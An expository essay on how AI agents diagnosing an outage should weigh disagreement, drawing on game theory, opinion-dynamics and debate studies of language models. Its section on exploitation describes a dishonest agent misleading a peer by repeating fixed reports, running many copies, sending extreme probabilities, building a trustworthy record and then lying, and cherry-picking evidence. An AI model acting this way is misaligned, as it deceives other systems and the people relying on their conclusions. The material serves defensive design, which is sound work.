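The only equilibrium is for A to reconsider and B to switch. B does better by switching (0.949) than by reconsidering (0.931) because its fresh answers are wrong 40% of the time. If B reconsiders, the agents stop once A's answer matches one of these unreliable answers, whereas if B switches, they stop once A gives the same answer twice in a row, which is a better check. If A is right 90% of the time, B should reconsider only if it is right at least 75% of the time.

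As the left column shows, if B never changes its answer and A keeps reconsidering until they agree, A ends up with B's answer, whether right or wrong, and so with B's accuracy of 0.60. A would lose 30 percentage points of accuracy by reconsidering against such a B, and gain only 3 to 5 points against a B that reconsiders or switches. A should play this version of the game only if it thinks the chance that B never changes its answer is below roughly 10%. If the reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.7, the possible loss and gain would both be about 10 points, and A could accept a chance of up to about one half.

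A limit on the number of rounds removes this danger. In an appendix, Heesen and van der Kolk consider a game with a single round, in which an agent that reconsiders does so once and keeps the result whether or not it matches the other's answer. A's chance of being right is then

pq + p × (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q).

The first term covers cases where both agents start with the right answer, and the second covers cases where they disagree and A's fresh answer is right. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the total is 0.918 whatever B does, compared with 0.900 if A stays. For two agents that are each right 80% of the time, the total is 0.896, and staying is no longer an equilibrium.

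In the single-round game, the formula implies that A should reconsider rather than stay whenever B is right more than half the time, however much better A is, because disagreement with such an agent is evidence that A has made a mistake. In the example, A's first answer is right in only 86% of the cases where B disagrees, but a fresh answer from A is right 90% of the time. B should still switch to A's answer rather than reconsider, because A's first answer is right 90% of the time overall and B can't do as well alone.

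### What the game leaves out

Heesen and van der Kolk list several assumptions that another model could change. The agents can't change strategy during the game, even if the other agent hasn't changed its view in ten rounds. They also can't end the game by suspending judgment, although an agent that tells an engineer "we couldn't settle this" may be more useful than one that guesses.

In a second version of the single-round game, an agent that suspends judgment doesn't look again and receives a value between 0 and 1 for ending undecided. For equally reliable agents, suspending is better than staying if this value is above 1/2 and worse if it is below. The value depends on the decision. It may be much more than 1/2 if the company can safely leave a page offline for an hour while a person investigates, but less than 1/2 if every minute offline is expensive.

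The restriction to yes-or-no answers matters more for A and B, who usually exchange probabilities. Zollman (2019), in *The theory of games as a tool for the social epistemologist*, studies two people who have exhausted their arguments and still hold different credences. Each cares equally about both people's accuracy. Zollman proves that, on common ways of scoring accuracy, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each would rather both compromise than neither, but each does better by refusing to compromise, whatever the other does.

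The table uses the figures 0.8 and 0.7 as an example. It shows how far A expects the two agents' combined squared error to exceed the minimum, which is the error A would expect if both agents had A's credence. Lower values are better.

| | B keeps 0.7 | B moves to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps 0.8 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| A moves to 0.75 | 0.0125 | 0.0050 |

A prefers a joint compromise (0.0050) to no compromise (0.0100). But A thinks 0.8 is right, so moving away from it looks like a loss whatever B does. The same holds for B at 0.7. Even if they could bind themselves to compromise, they would have to bargain over the figure, because both would prefer any shared credence between about 0.73 and 0.77 to staying apart, and A would want the top of that range.

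This argument against moving is weaker than it may appear, because Zollman's agents judge every option by their current credences and so don't treat the remaining disagreement as evidence. If B's 0.7 is evidence about the outage, A has a reason to move whatever B does in return. The dilemma rules out only compromise for its own sake between agents that have already learned everything they can from each other. A designer who controls both agents can impose such a compromise, but agents with different owners would need an agreement that each has a reason to break.

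### Asking a language model again

Heesen and van der Kolk assume that an agent that reconsiders is as likely to be right as it was the first time, and that its new answer doesn't depend on its old one. A program can nearly meet both conditions by opening a new session with the same model and giving it the same logs, without mentioning the first answer or the disagreement.

Reconsidering works only if the model chooses its words partly at random and can't see its first answer. If the program always takes the most probable next word, the model will tend to repeat its answer, so reconsidering will use extra computation and usually give the same result as staying. The program has to hide the first answer because models stick to answers they can see, as Gemma did in the latitude experiment.

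Asking a model to reread its own reasoning may be no better than doing nothing. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, built groups of small language models that rank policy options, each from an assigned point of view such as safety or practicality. In one version, the models reread their reasoning and checked whether it fitted that point of view. No model changed its vote in 10 test runs.

According to Sela, models with about 8 billion parameters either kept their position completely or abandoned it when they read a counter-argument. When they read several critiques at once, they switched to whichever option nobody had criticized. A designer who asks such a model to reconsider after another agent objects may therefore find that it just stays or switches. The questions had no correct answers and the models were small, so stronger models working on an outage may do better. Starting a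 fresh session avoids the problem for models of any size.

Some questions are harder than others for both agents, and using fresh sessions doesn't change that. The game gives each agent a single reliability, but in practice an agent that is right 80% of the time overall may be almost always right about common faults and usually wrong about rare ones.

Heesen and van der Kolk don't work through such a case, but their formula can be applied to each kind of question separately. Suppose both agents are right with probability 0.95 on 80% of questions and with probability 0.2 on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time overall. If both reconsider until they agree, the results are:

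| | Share of questions | Right if both stay | Right if both reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| Hard | 20% | 0.20 | 0.059 |
| All | 100% | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Reconsidering now raises accuracy by one point instead of fourteen. It lowers accuracy on hard questions, because repeated answers move the agents toward their most common answer, which is usually false on those questions.

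Most of the remaining benefit comes from the first repeat. If each agent reconsiders only once, accuracy is 0.815, slightly higher than if they continue until they agree, because persistent disagreement is a sign of a hard question. In this example, the agents disagree twice in a row on about 3% of questions, and three-quarters of those are hard. If the agents then continue until they agree, they are right only 30% of the time, which is worse than picking one of the two disputed answers at random.

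In the original model, by contrast, a match between two agents with a fixed reliability of 0.8 is right 94% of the time, even if it comes after ten disagreements. Heesen and van der Kolk also test a version in which agents tend to repeat their mistakes. If each agent repeats its previous answer three-quarters of the time and reconsiders independently the rest of the time, their formula lowers that figure to 90%. They conclude that such correlation makes little difference to their results. But the agents in that version always reconsider independently eventually. On a question that a model systematically gets wrong, reconsidering is likely to produce the same mistake.

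New evidence can help agents when sampling again can't. Suppose that after disagreeing, the agents query a database they hadn't used before, and this raises their chance of being right on hard questions from 0.2 to 0.6. They would then settle 86% of their disagreements correctly, up from 57% when they only sample again. Overall accuracy would rise to 0.85. It can't go much higher because on many hard questions the agents agree on a wrong answer at the start and never reconsider.

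For A, this suggests a short procedure when B gives the opposite answer:

1. If B's record on this kind of question is much better, switch.
2. Otherwise, answer once more in a fresh session that shows neither earlier answer.
3. If A and B still disagree, look for evidence that neither has used.
4. If there is none, report the disagreement to the engineer.

A company can replay old outages to check whether its agents need the third step. If matches that come after one or two disagreements are right about as often as immediate matches, the simple model fits and resampling is worthwhile. If the later matches are right much less often, the disputed questions are mostly hard ones.

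### What suits the group

The best choice for A may not be the best policy for a group that investigates a problem over many rounds. In 2010, the philosopher Igor Douven compared the two policies in a simulation. His agents try to estimate a number, such as the share of users an outage affects, and in each round they take a new and imprecise measurement. They update by the rule

new opinion = w × average of current opinions + (1 − w) × new measurement.

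Conciliatory agents average their own opinion with all others within 0.1 of it, and set w at 0.9. Steadfast agents use only their own opinion, and set w at 0.5. The steadfast agents quickly got fairly close to the truth but then got no closer. The conciliatory agents took longer but ended up much closer. Douven concluded that the right response to disagreement depends on whether speed or accuracy matters more. Douven and Kelp similarly argued that it may depend on the purpose of the investigation.

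In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues trace this trade-off to the different values of w. A simple calculation supports them by showing the same trade-off between speed and accuracy in an agent that never hears from anyone. Such an agent closes half its distance from the truth in one round if w is 0.5, but needs between six and seven rounds if w is 0.9. In the long run, its typical error is about two and a half times as large when w is 0.5, because the error in each new measurement affects its estimate more. When Justin and colleagues set w at 0.5 for everyone, the conciliatory agents were at least as accurate as the steadfast ones, and speed depended mainly on w.

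Douven's rule also averages the estimates themselves, which isn't what philosophers usually mean by conciliation. As he acknowledges, two diners who calculated shares of $43 and $45 would become confident in $44, a figure neither has any reason to believe.

Justin and colleagues built a different simulation, which separates what agents believe from what they investigate. Groups of 3 to 12 agents try to find out which of two slot machines is better. One pays out 50.1% of the time and the other 50.0%. In each round, every agent chooses a machine, plays it 1,000 times and shares the results with everyone. The agents then update on all the results and learn one another's estimates. Over 1,000 plays, luck typically moves the observed rate by about 1.6 percentage points, far more than the 0.1-point difference between the machines, so early results are often misleading.

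The simulation compared three ways of responding to others' estimates. Steadfast agents ignore those estimates but still use the shared results. One kind of conciliatory agent adopts the group's average. The other keeps its own estimate but holds it less firmly, so new results change it more. The researchers combined these with three ways of choosing a machine and ran each combination 1,000 times for every group size, with 10,000 rounds per run.

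| How agents choose a machine | Which groups found the better machine more often |
|---|---|
| Always play the one that seems better | Steadfast, by a clear margin |
| Play the other one 0.5% of the time | No difference |
| Switch only after the other has seemed better for 10 rounds | Steadfast |

Conciliation did harm in the first case because agents with the same estimates all play the same machine. If early luck favors the worse machine, the whole group switches to it, stops collecting results from the better one and may never discover the mistake. Steadfast agents start with different estimates and keep some of those differences for a while, so someone is more likely to keep playing the better machine.

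A small amount of exploration removed the problem. A 0.5% chance per agent per round means that somebody in a group of ten tries the less popular machine about once every 20 rounds. Making agents wait 50 rounds before switching, instead of 10, also helped. Conciliatory groups of ten then found the better machine 93.1% of the time, and steadfast groups 95.7%.

The simulation can't show how much another agent's opinion is worth as evidence, because every agent sees all the results. Their estimates differ only because they started from different assumptions, so averaging them adds no information. Conciliation therefore has almost no possible benefit in this model, and it does harm because agents that agree about what is probably true also stop looking into anything else.

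A designer can keep agents investigating different explanations without making them stubborn. If A and B both come to think that the software change is the likelier cause, the coordinating program can still send B to check the disks, and B doesn't have to believe that a disk failed to do so. This is harder when a test is expensive or when pursuing an unlikely explanation would delay a repair. But unlike telling B to ignore A, it doesn't make B's beliefs less accurate.

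A group may also lack variety from the start. Sela tested this with policy questions on which reasonable people differ. Three agents argued for one option each, then seven others read the debate and ranked the options, each from its assigned point of view. In some groups every agent ran on Mistral-7B, while in others the seven judges ran on seven different models of similar size. There were 60 deliberations on child welfare and 60 on housing.

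On child welfare, the leading option received an average of about five and a half of the seven votes when all the judges ran on one model, and about four and a half when they ran on different models. On housing, the leading option's average fell from about four and a half votes to a little over three. The single-model groups chose public housing in 23 of 25 runs, while the mixed groups split mainly between rent control (15 of 35) and public housing (12 of 35).

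Sela calls the first pattern *artificial consensus* because agents with supposedly different priorities agree for reasons unrelated to the merits of the options. These judges never saw one another's rankings, so they couldn't have been giving in to each other, and telling them to be steadfast would not have helped. They agreed because they shared a model, or because the same debate had persuaded them all.

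The comparison probably overstates the effect of variety alone. Sela matched each of the seven models to the point of view it expressed best in earlier tests, so the mixed groups also had models better suited to their roles. The single-model groups all used the same model, and a different one might have agreed with itself less. A wider spread of votes is also not more accurate, since these questions have no correct answers. Sela cites other work in which mixing models did not reduce agreement on factual questions.

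Even so, the result is a warning for a company that runs one model as a "database expert", a "security reviewer" and a "network engineer" and is reassured when all three blame the software change. The job titles may change how the agents write much more than what they conclude. To find out, the company can rerun some past outages with a different model in each role and check whether the agents still agree.

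## How a conciliating agent can be exploited

Agents that share a model can mislead one another by accident, but an agent can also mislead on purpose. Suppose B belongs to the company that supplied the software change, and that company wants the outage blamed on something else. If A is conciliatory, B can change A's answer without knowing anything about the outage.

A could protect itself by never updating on other agents' confidence, but it would lose the corrections that honest agents offer. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, debated questions about cause and effect. When their first answers differed, debate turned a wrong answer into a right one far more often than the reverse. The designer therefore has to limit the damage a dishonest agent can do while still letting A learn from honest ones.

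### An agent that never changes its report

Suppose agent A starts with a confidence of 0.9 and averages its latest figure with agent B's in every round, while B always reports 0.1. A moves to 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.2. The gap halves each time, and after ten rounds A is at 0.101. B has offered no new evidence since its first report, and may have had none then.

Giving B less weight only delays this. If A puts a weight of 0.1 on B, A falls to 0.82 after one round and below 0.5 after seven, but still ends at 0.1. The same figures apply to a group of ten agents where one is stuck at 0.1 and the other nine start at 0.9 and adopt the average of all ten reports each round.

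*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) models a network in which stubborn agents never change their beliefs. The other agents, called regular agents, meet their neighbors at random times and move part of the way toward the belief of the neighbor they meet. The paper proves that if all the stubborn agents that influence a regular agent, directly or through others, hold the same belief, the regular agent converges to that belief with probability one, whatever it believed at first and however many other regular agents it listens to.

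If the stubborn agents disagree with one another, the beliefs of the agents they influence never settle. In the simplest case, a regular agent meets two stubborn agents equally often, one with its belief fixed at 0 and the other at 1, and moves halfway toward whichever it meets. In the long run, its belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If it moves only a tenth of the way each time, its belief typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.11 instead of 0.29, but still averages 0.5.

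The regular agent's own starting belief has no effect on that average. An operator therefore can't fix this by adding a second stubborn agent with the opposing view, because A would waver between two fixed opinions and its own reading of the logs would still have no effect.

A can defend itself better by averaging B's report with its own initial 0.9 instead of its latest figure. A then moves to 0.5 and stays there however often B repeats itself. However, A may miss new information behind a repeated figure. In the earlier exchange about timeouts and layout changes, B learned something from A's second 0.8 that it could not have learned from the first. An honest B can avoid this problem by naming any new evidence behind its second report.

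Limiting the number of rounds helps too. In the group of ten, two rounds bring the honest agents down only to 0.75.

A stubborn agent is fairly easy to find in a log because its stated confidence never changes, but an agent that occasionally gives way is harder to spot. In *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009) studied "forceful" agents, which sometimes influence others without changing their own views but occasionally update too. In this model, everyone eventually agrees, and the forceful agents' views may become more moderate before they spread.

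A forceful agent's power to distort the outcome depends on its position. In one example, six agents form two clusters of three, joined by a single link. If the forceful agent influences an agent in the other cluster through that link, each member of its own cluster gets a weight of 0.21 in the expected consensus, and each member of the other cluster gets 0.125. If the forceful agent's cluster starts at 0.1 and the other at 0.9, the expected consensus is then 0.4, whereas an equally weighted average would be 0.5. If the forceful agent influences only a member of its own cluster, the expected consensus stays at 0.5.

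An operator should therefore watch agents that connect otherwise separate groups, such as one that carries messages between the database team's agents and the network team's. In large, well-connected networks, the distortion from a few forceful agents with limited reach shrinks toward zero. A fully stubborn agent would still bring the others to its view in such a network, but it would take longer.

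### One opinion counted many times

Now suppose A's confidence is 0.2, and a hardware supplier wants A to blame the software. The supplier runs several copies of one agent, and each copy reports 0.9. The table shows A's confidence after it combines all the reports at once.

| Copies reporting 0.9 | Linear average | Multiplication of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.9994 |
| 9 | 0.83 | above 0.9999999 |

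It takes more copies to shift the median. If five honest agents are at 0.2, adding four copies leaves the median at 0.2, but adding six moves it to 0.9. The supplier can easily open more sessions, so A can learn almost nothing from the number of agents unless it knows who runs them.

Language models are vulnerable to a wrong majority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) tested groups of agents on logical reasoning problems. Agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, did so only 3.6% of the time in one of the mixed groups.

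*SLMJury* (2026) describes a debate among three copies of Qwen3-4B that differed only in how much randomness they used. When the copies disagreed at the start, wrong peers persuaded the correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases. Accuracy fell slightly, from 87.81% for one agent to 87.04% after debate. None of these agents was trying to mislead the others, but an attacker with enough copies could create a wrong majority at will.

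One defense is to count all copies of a model that belong to one owner as a single source, but this can discard evidence when the copies have done different work. If A averages, nine copies then move it to 0.55, just as one would. But suppose four copies each read a different server's log and each found independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. A should move from 0.2 to 0.80, but if it counts the copies as one source, it moves only to 0.33.

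A can recover most of this loss by counting separate pieces of evidence instead of agents, using the identifiers attached to each message. It should give extra weight only to evidence it can look up, since an attacker could invent a different log line for every copy. The operator also has to know who owns each agent, because copies of one model can join under different names.

### One extreme report

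A single agent can have as much effect as a crowd under some updating formulas. Suppose A's confidence is again 0.2 and it hears one report.

| Formula | B reports 0.9 | B reports 0.999 | B reports 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear averaging | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Averaging log-odds | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.998 |
| Multiplication of odds | 0.69 | 0.996 | 0.999996 |

Under linear averaging, B can't push A above 0.60, because no report can exceed 1. The other two formulas have no such limit. If B reports exactly 1, its odds are infinite, so A becomes certain and no later evidence can change that. This is reason enough for a program to reject reports of 0 and 1.

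Multiplication can therefore be the best formula when everyone is honest and the worst under attack. If B is honest and calibrated, its evidence is independent of A's, and the prior is 0.5, then multiplication's answer of 0.996 is right and the average of 0.60 is much too low. If B's report is worthless, A should stay at 0.2, and multiplication gives the worst result of the three. Linear averaging has a smaller expected squared distance from the right answer than multiplication once the chance that B's 0.999 is worthless exceeds about one in four.

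A doesn't have to choose between the two formulas. It can include the possibility of an attack in the likelihood ratio. Let m be the probability that B is an attacker who always reports 0.999. Let h₁ be the chance that an honest B would report 0.999 if the software change caused the outage, and h₀ the chance if it didn't. Then

likelihood ratio = ((1 − m) × h₁ + m) / ((1 − m) × h₀ + m).

Suppose h₁ is 10% and h₀ is 0.01%, so an honest report of 0.999 has a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

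| Chance that B is an attacker | Likelihood ratio of 0.999 | A's credence, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.996 |
| 1% | 10.8 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 0.26 |

Even a slight suspicion has a large effect, because an attacker can report 0.999 every time, while an honest agent would rarely have grounds to. *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* makes the same general point, that Bayesian agents won't update much on what a sender says if they think it is likely to be misleading them.

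A simpler version caps the likelihood ratio for each source. With a cap of 4, no unverified report from B can move A from 0.2 to above 0.5, or from 0.8 to below 0.5. The cap has to cover everything B sends about the case, because three messages capped separately could multiply A's odds by 64. All the agents that one owner runs should also share one cap.

A cap limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker who knows the cap can always shift A's confidence by the maximum allowed. The cap also makes A underreact when B has found something decisive. If B has reproduced the fault and honestly reports 0.999, A stops at 0.50 when it should be at 0.996. A lower cap protects A better from attackers but makes it slower to learn from such discoveries.

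### Discarding the highest and lowest reports

With more than two agents, A can drop the highest and lowest reports and average the rest. Suppose four honest agents report 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25, and an attacker reports 0.999. The plain average is 0.36. Without 0.15 and 0.999, the average is 0.22, close to the honest agents' average of 0.20.

In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) worked out when this method, called a *truncated mean*, is the best available. In their model, each expert answers yes or no. Honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may overlap in any way. Up to k of the experts are attackers, who know the truth, can see everyone's reports and can coordinate. Guo and Kong measured each rule by its worst-case regret relative to someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how they are related.

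There is a proof that when up to k agents may be attackers and error means the absolute distance from the truth, no rule does better than dropping the k lowest and k highest reports and averaging the rest. For example, suppose seven of ten agents blame the software change, and up to two of the ten may be attackers. Agent A drops the two lowest and two highest reports. Five of the remaining six blame the change, so A's figure is 0.83.

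The proof requires the share of attackers to be below a limit that depends on how informative the honest reports are. Below that limit, the regret that attackers add depends on their share of the group, γ, and not on their number. It is at most proportional to γ / (1 − 2γ), which is 0.125 when 10% of the agents are attackers and 0.75 when 30% are. Inviting more agents therefore helps only if the newcomers include a smaller share of attackers than the existing group.

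A slightly different rule is best for squared error, and Guo and Kong give a formula for it. They tested their rules by combining the outputs of several image classifiers. The rules beat majority voting and plain averaging, especially on squared error, though majority voting also did well on absolute error.

These guarantees don't extend to agents such as A and B, which exchange probabilities. Guo and Kong found that when experts can give a wider range of reports and their evidence can be related in more ways, even a small group of attackers can do serious harm. With at most k attackers, trimming still keeps A's figure within the range of the honest reports, but that range may be wide.

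Engineers use a similar method, called *resilient consensus*, for repeated exchange. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a version in which each agent, in every round, ignores the F highest and F lowest figures among its neighbors, then takes a weighted average of the rest and its own. As *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) explains, no agent has to know the whole network or identify which neighbors are faulty.

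The method works if no honest agent has more than F faulty neighbors and the network is *(2F + 1)-robust*. This means that for any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with at least 2F + 1 neighbors outside its own group. If every agent hears every other, five agents are enough to tolerate one faulty agent, and nine are enough to tolerate two.

According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022), this condition guarantees that the honest agents eventually agree and that their figures always stay between the lowest and highest honest starting figures. The slightly weaker condition of 2F-robustness isn't enough, since some networks that meet it never reach agreement. Even the stronger condition only keeps the agreed figure within the starting range, so if honest agents start at 0.1 and 0.9, an attacker may still influence where between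 those figures they settle.

Trimming can also prevent agreement when no agent is faulty. Zhang and colleagues consider a network of two equal halves, in which every agent hears everyone in its own half and one agent in the other. Suppose there are ten agents, with one half at 0.8 and the other at 0.3. If each agent drops the highest and lowest values it hears, it drops the only value from the other half, so no agent ever changes its confidence. Yet the network is well connected by the usual measure, because splitting it requires removing at least five agents.

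Trimming can also discard the report of an honest agent that has found something new. Suppose four agents read the same log and report 0.2, while a fifth queries the database and reports 0.95. Trimming removes the 0.95 and leaves 0.2. A can't tell from the numbers alone whether the fifth agent is honest or an attacker. Trimming is impossible when there are only two agents, such as A and B.

### Weighting agents by their record

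A can also give more weight to agents that have been right before. *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this to multi-agent debate. Each agent keeps a memory of past debates. For a new question, it retrieves similar cases and estimates how often each peer was right when that peer took a similar position. The program then marks a peer's answer as high confidence if the estimate is above 0.55 and low confidence if it is below 0.45.

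Jin and colleagues report that their system consistently outperforms existing methods on mathematics, economics, engineering and factual questions. The system needs some signal of which past answers were right, such as an answer key, a model that checks answers, or the result of running code.

In one theoretical model, when m agents share the same error, the pull toward that error grows in proportion to m. Giving each agent a weight of α reduces the pull to α × m. If A multiplies odds and gives nine copies a weight of 0.2 each, they count as 1.8 agents. But their owner can run 45 copies and recover the effect of nine at full weight. If A weights agents by track record, it therefore also needs to limit each owner's total weight.

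An attacker can also build a good record and then exploit it. Suppose B reports honestly on routine outages for months, until A gives B's verdict a likelihood ratio of 19. B then lies about one outage that matters to its owner, and A's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.83. Matching cases by subject gives some protection if B has never handled a serious outage before. Capping the likelihood ratio at 4 would have limited A to 0.50, whatever B's record.

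New agents have no record. If the program gives them full weight, an attacker with a bad record can return under a new name, but if it gives them none, honest newcomers can't contribute. A reasonable compromise is a small starting weight that grows as their answers are confirmed, though the group will then learn slowly from an unusually good newcomer.

An agent must get B's track record from the program that keeps it rather than from B. Batra (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested three open-weight models and found that a peer's stated track record influenced all of them more than its professional status did. Relying on a track record is sensible if the record is true. But B can easily write that it has been right 95% of the time, and a model that can't check the claim may believe it.

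An agent can weigh other agents' claims by their measured access to the evidence instead of their track record. In *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025) consider self-driving vehicles that disagree about whether a pedestrian is in the road. They rank the vehicles by distance and viewing angle. Under one of their rules, a vehicle changes its belief only if two better-placed vehicles contradict it.

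Saidi and colleagues designed this rule for honest errors, but it would also resist some attacks. Badly placed vehicles would have no effect, no matter how many there were. One dishonest vehicle couldn't force a change without the other's agreement, but it could block a change that the first vehicle ought to make. The program could rank outage agents by which logs they have opened, as long as it checks the access records itself.

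### Control over the order of reports

An attacker who controls the order in which agents meet may not need a dishonest agent. When A averages with several agents in turn, its result depends on the order because the last agent gets the most weight. Suppose A is at 0.5 and four honest agents are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If A meets them in that order, it ends at 0.64. In the reverse order, it ends at 0.36. If an engineer undoes the software change whenever A ends above 0.5, the attacker can decide whether the change is undone by choosing the order.

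Philosophers often test an update rule by asking whether a bettor could exploit it. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a bet pays $1 if the software change caused the outage, and A will buy or sell it at a price equal to its credence that the change was the cause. Does the order dependence of averaging guarantee A a loss?

If A trades only once, after hearing everyone, the scheduler can influence whether A pays $0.64 or $0.36 for the bet. But the scheduler can't be sure of a profit, because A can win at either price.

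An owner who runs two copies of A can be made to lose money for certain. If the copies meet B and C in different orders, as in the earlier calculation, one ends at 0.60 and the other at 0.525. A bettor can then buy the bet from the copy at 0.525 for 52.5 cents and sell it to the copy at 0.60 for 60 cents. The owner loses 7.5 cents whatever caused the outage.

A single copy can also lose for certain if it trades between reports and treats repeated reports as new. Suppose two stubborn agents take turns telling A 0.1 and 0.9, and A averages its latest figure with each report. A's figure soon alternates between about 0.37 and 0.63. The bettor buys from A at 0.37 and sells back at 0.63, making about 27 cents each cycle. The bettor can do this without any information about the outage, as long as it controls what A hears.

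This last condition matters because a bettor who knows more than A about the outage could make money from even an ideal Bayesian. A single average can agree with Bayes' rule, as it did when A wasn't sure which report the message queue had delivered, so the argument doesn't show that averaging is always irrational. The sure losses come from letting order matter when it carries no information, and from counting the same report repeatedly.

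Few agents take bets, but many take actions that are disruptive to reverse. If A undoes the change whenever its credence rises above 0.5 and restores it whenever its credence falls below, the two stubborn agents could keep A switching indefinitely, adding a little downtime with each switch.

The defense is to collect sealed initial reports and combine them in one step, with a formula that ignores their order. This takes longer, and an agent can hold up the decision by withholding its report. A deadline prevents this, but A may then have to act without a report from an honest agent that is still reading its logs.

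### Arguments, and evidence that A can check

An agent can also mislead others with arguments. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates between stronger and weaker models. Accuracy sometimes fell as the debate went on, even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Agents often gave up correct answers after reading a peer's reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed reasoning instead of challenging it.

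These were ordinary mistakes, and an agent that chose its arguments to mislead might do more damage. The experiment with Gemma comes closer to an attack because the researchers controlled what the adviser said. Gemma often changed its answer when the adviser gave an opposing one without any argument.

Batra studied how debate leads models to change their answers, using 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. For comparison, the models also reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. In both conditions, the models picked an answer before writing any reasons. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer, this early pick matched the final answer 65.4% of the time in debate, compared with 22.3% when the model reflected alone.

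In debate, the model had often moved toward the new answer before it wrote any explanation. So if A changes its mind and gives a convincing reason, that reason may not show that A checked B's argument. Unanimous agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. On questions with known answers, debate was slightly more accurate than a vote on the first answers, but it raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with reflection.

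A safer policy is for A to make large moves only on evidence it can check for itself. Marchal and colleagues recommend something similar for AI agents in general. They argue that others should be able to test an agent's claims, and that technical systems should record where information came from. Theirs is a proposal and not an experiment, but A could apply it as follows:

1. Let all the unverified reports from any one owner change A's odds by a total factor of at most 2 in either direction.
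2. For a larger move, ask for the query or log line behind the report.
3. Run the query or open the log directly, and update on the result instead of B's description of it.

Suppose A puts the probability that a change caused an outage at 0.2. B reports 0.999, and A moves to 0.33 at first. B then says that the fault disappears when someone undoes the change on a test server. A runs that test and gets the same result. If this result is 100 times as likely when the change caused the outage as when it didn't, A applies that ratio to its original 0.2 and moves to 0.96. A gives B's earlier report no extra weight because it rested on the same test.

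This policy takes time, and an engineer may need a decision before A can run the test. A may also lack permission to see some of B's evidence. If that evidence is in a customer's private records, A may have to stay near 0.33 even if B is right, or ask a person with access to look.

B can also mislead A with genuine evidence. If B ran twenty tests and sent only the three that point away from the software change, A could repeat all three and find nothing wrong. A should therefore ask for the full list of tests, check it against the server's records if possible, and choose some tests of its own.

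## Giving agents a reason to report honestly

An agent may misreport its confidence even when it wants another agent to get the right answer. Suppose agent A's credence that a software change caused an outage is 0.3, agent B's is 0.6, and B knows that A will average the two numbers. If B reports 0.6, A moves only to 0.45. B has to report 0.9 to bring A to 0.6, the figure B thinks is right.

This works until A realizes that B is exaggerating. A can then translate the 0.9 back into 0.6 and average that with its own 0.3, ending at 0.45 again. B would now have to say 1.5 to reach its goal. Since it can't go above 1, it would say 1 for any credence of 0.475 or more, and A could no longer tell whether B was nearly certain or undecided.

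A's update rule creates this problem. If A and B shared a prior and A gave B's evidence its full Bayesian weight, an honest report would move A to the credence they both want it to have. B may also be wrong to aim for 0.6, since A's 0.3 may rest on evidence that B hasn't seen.

### What a message can carry when aims differ

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff and that the receiver can't check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. They showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals its information falls in.

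Suppose B's owner sells hardware, so B wants A's credence to end up 0.1 above B's own. B's credence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, A has no other evidence, and each agent tries to minimize the squared distance between A's final credence and its own target. Exact reports can't last, because A would subtract 0.1 and B would then add more. B can instead say "low" if its credence is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, and A can move to 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each interval. These vague messages can last because when B's credence is exactly 0.3, it wants A to be at 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so B prefers to say "low" at any credence below 0.3 and "high" at any credence above it.

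The table shows how many distinct messages can survive in this example.

| How far above its own credence B wants A's to be | Most messages that can differ in meaning |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

If the equilibrium has only one message, A learns nothing from B's report. Even if B states its confidence to two decimal places, A should treat all figures within an interval as the same message. Crawford and Sobel proved, under further assumptions, that the receiver (here, A) does better as the two parties' aims become more alike, provided they settle on the equilibrium with the most messages.

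B also loses from this. With a gap of 0.1, its expected squared loss is 0.041, compared with 0.010 if it could commit to honesty and A knew it had. B's owner may therefore welcome a system that penalizes lying.

### Dishonest votes from agents with the same aim

The political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that, under some voting rules, voters who want exactly the same outcome may still have a reason to vote against their own evidence.

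Suppose an engineer will undo the software change only if all three agents vote to undo it. Each agent has a different log that points to the right answer 70% of the time, the prior is even, and the agents only want the engineer to decide correctly. The third agent's log points away from the change, but its vote matters only if the other two vote to undo it. If those two vote honestly, both their logs point to the change. With two logs against one, the change is 70% likely to be the cause, so the third agent should vote to undo it.

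If all three vote honestly, the engineer decides correctly 65.8% of the time. If the third agent always votes to undo, this rises to 70%. But if all three agents reasoned this way, their votes would give the engineer no information about the logs.

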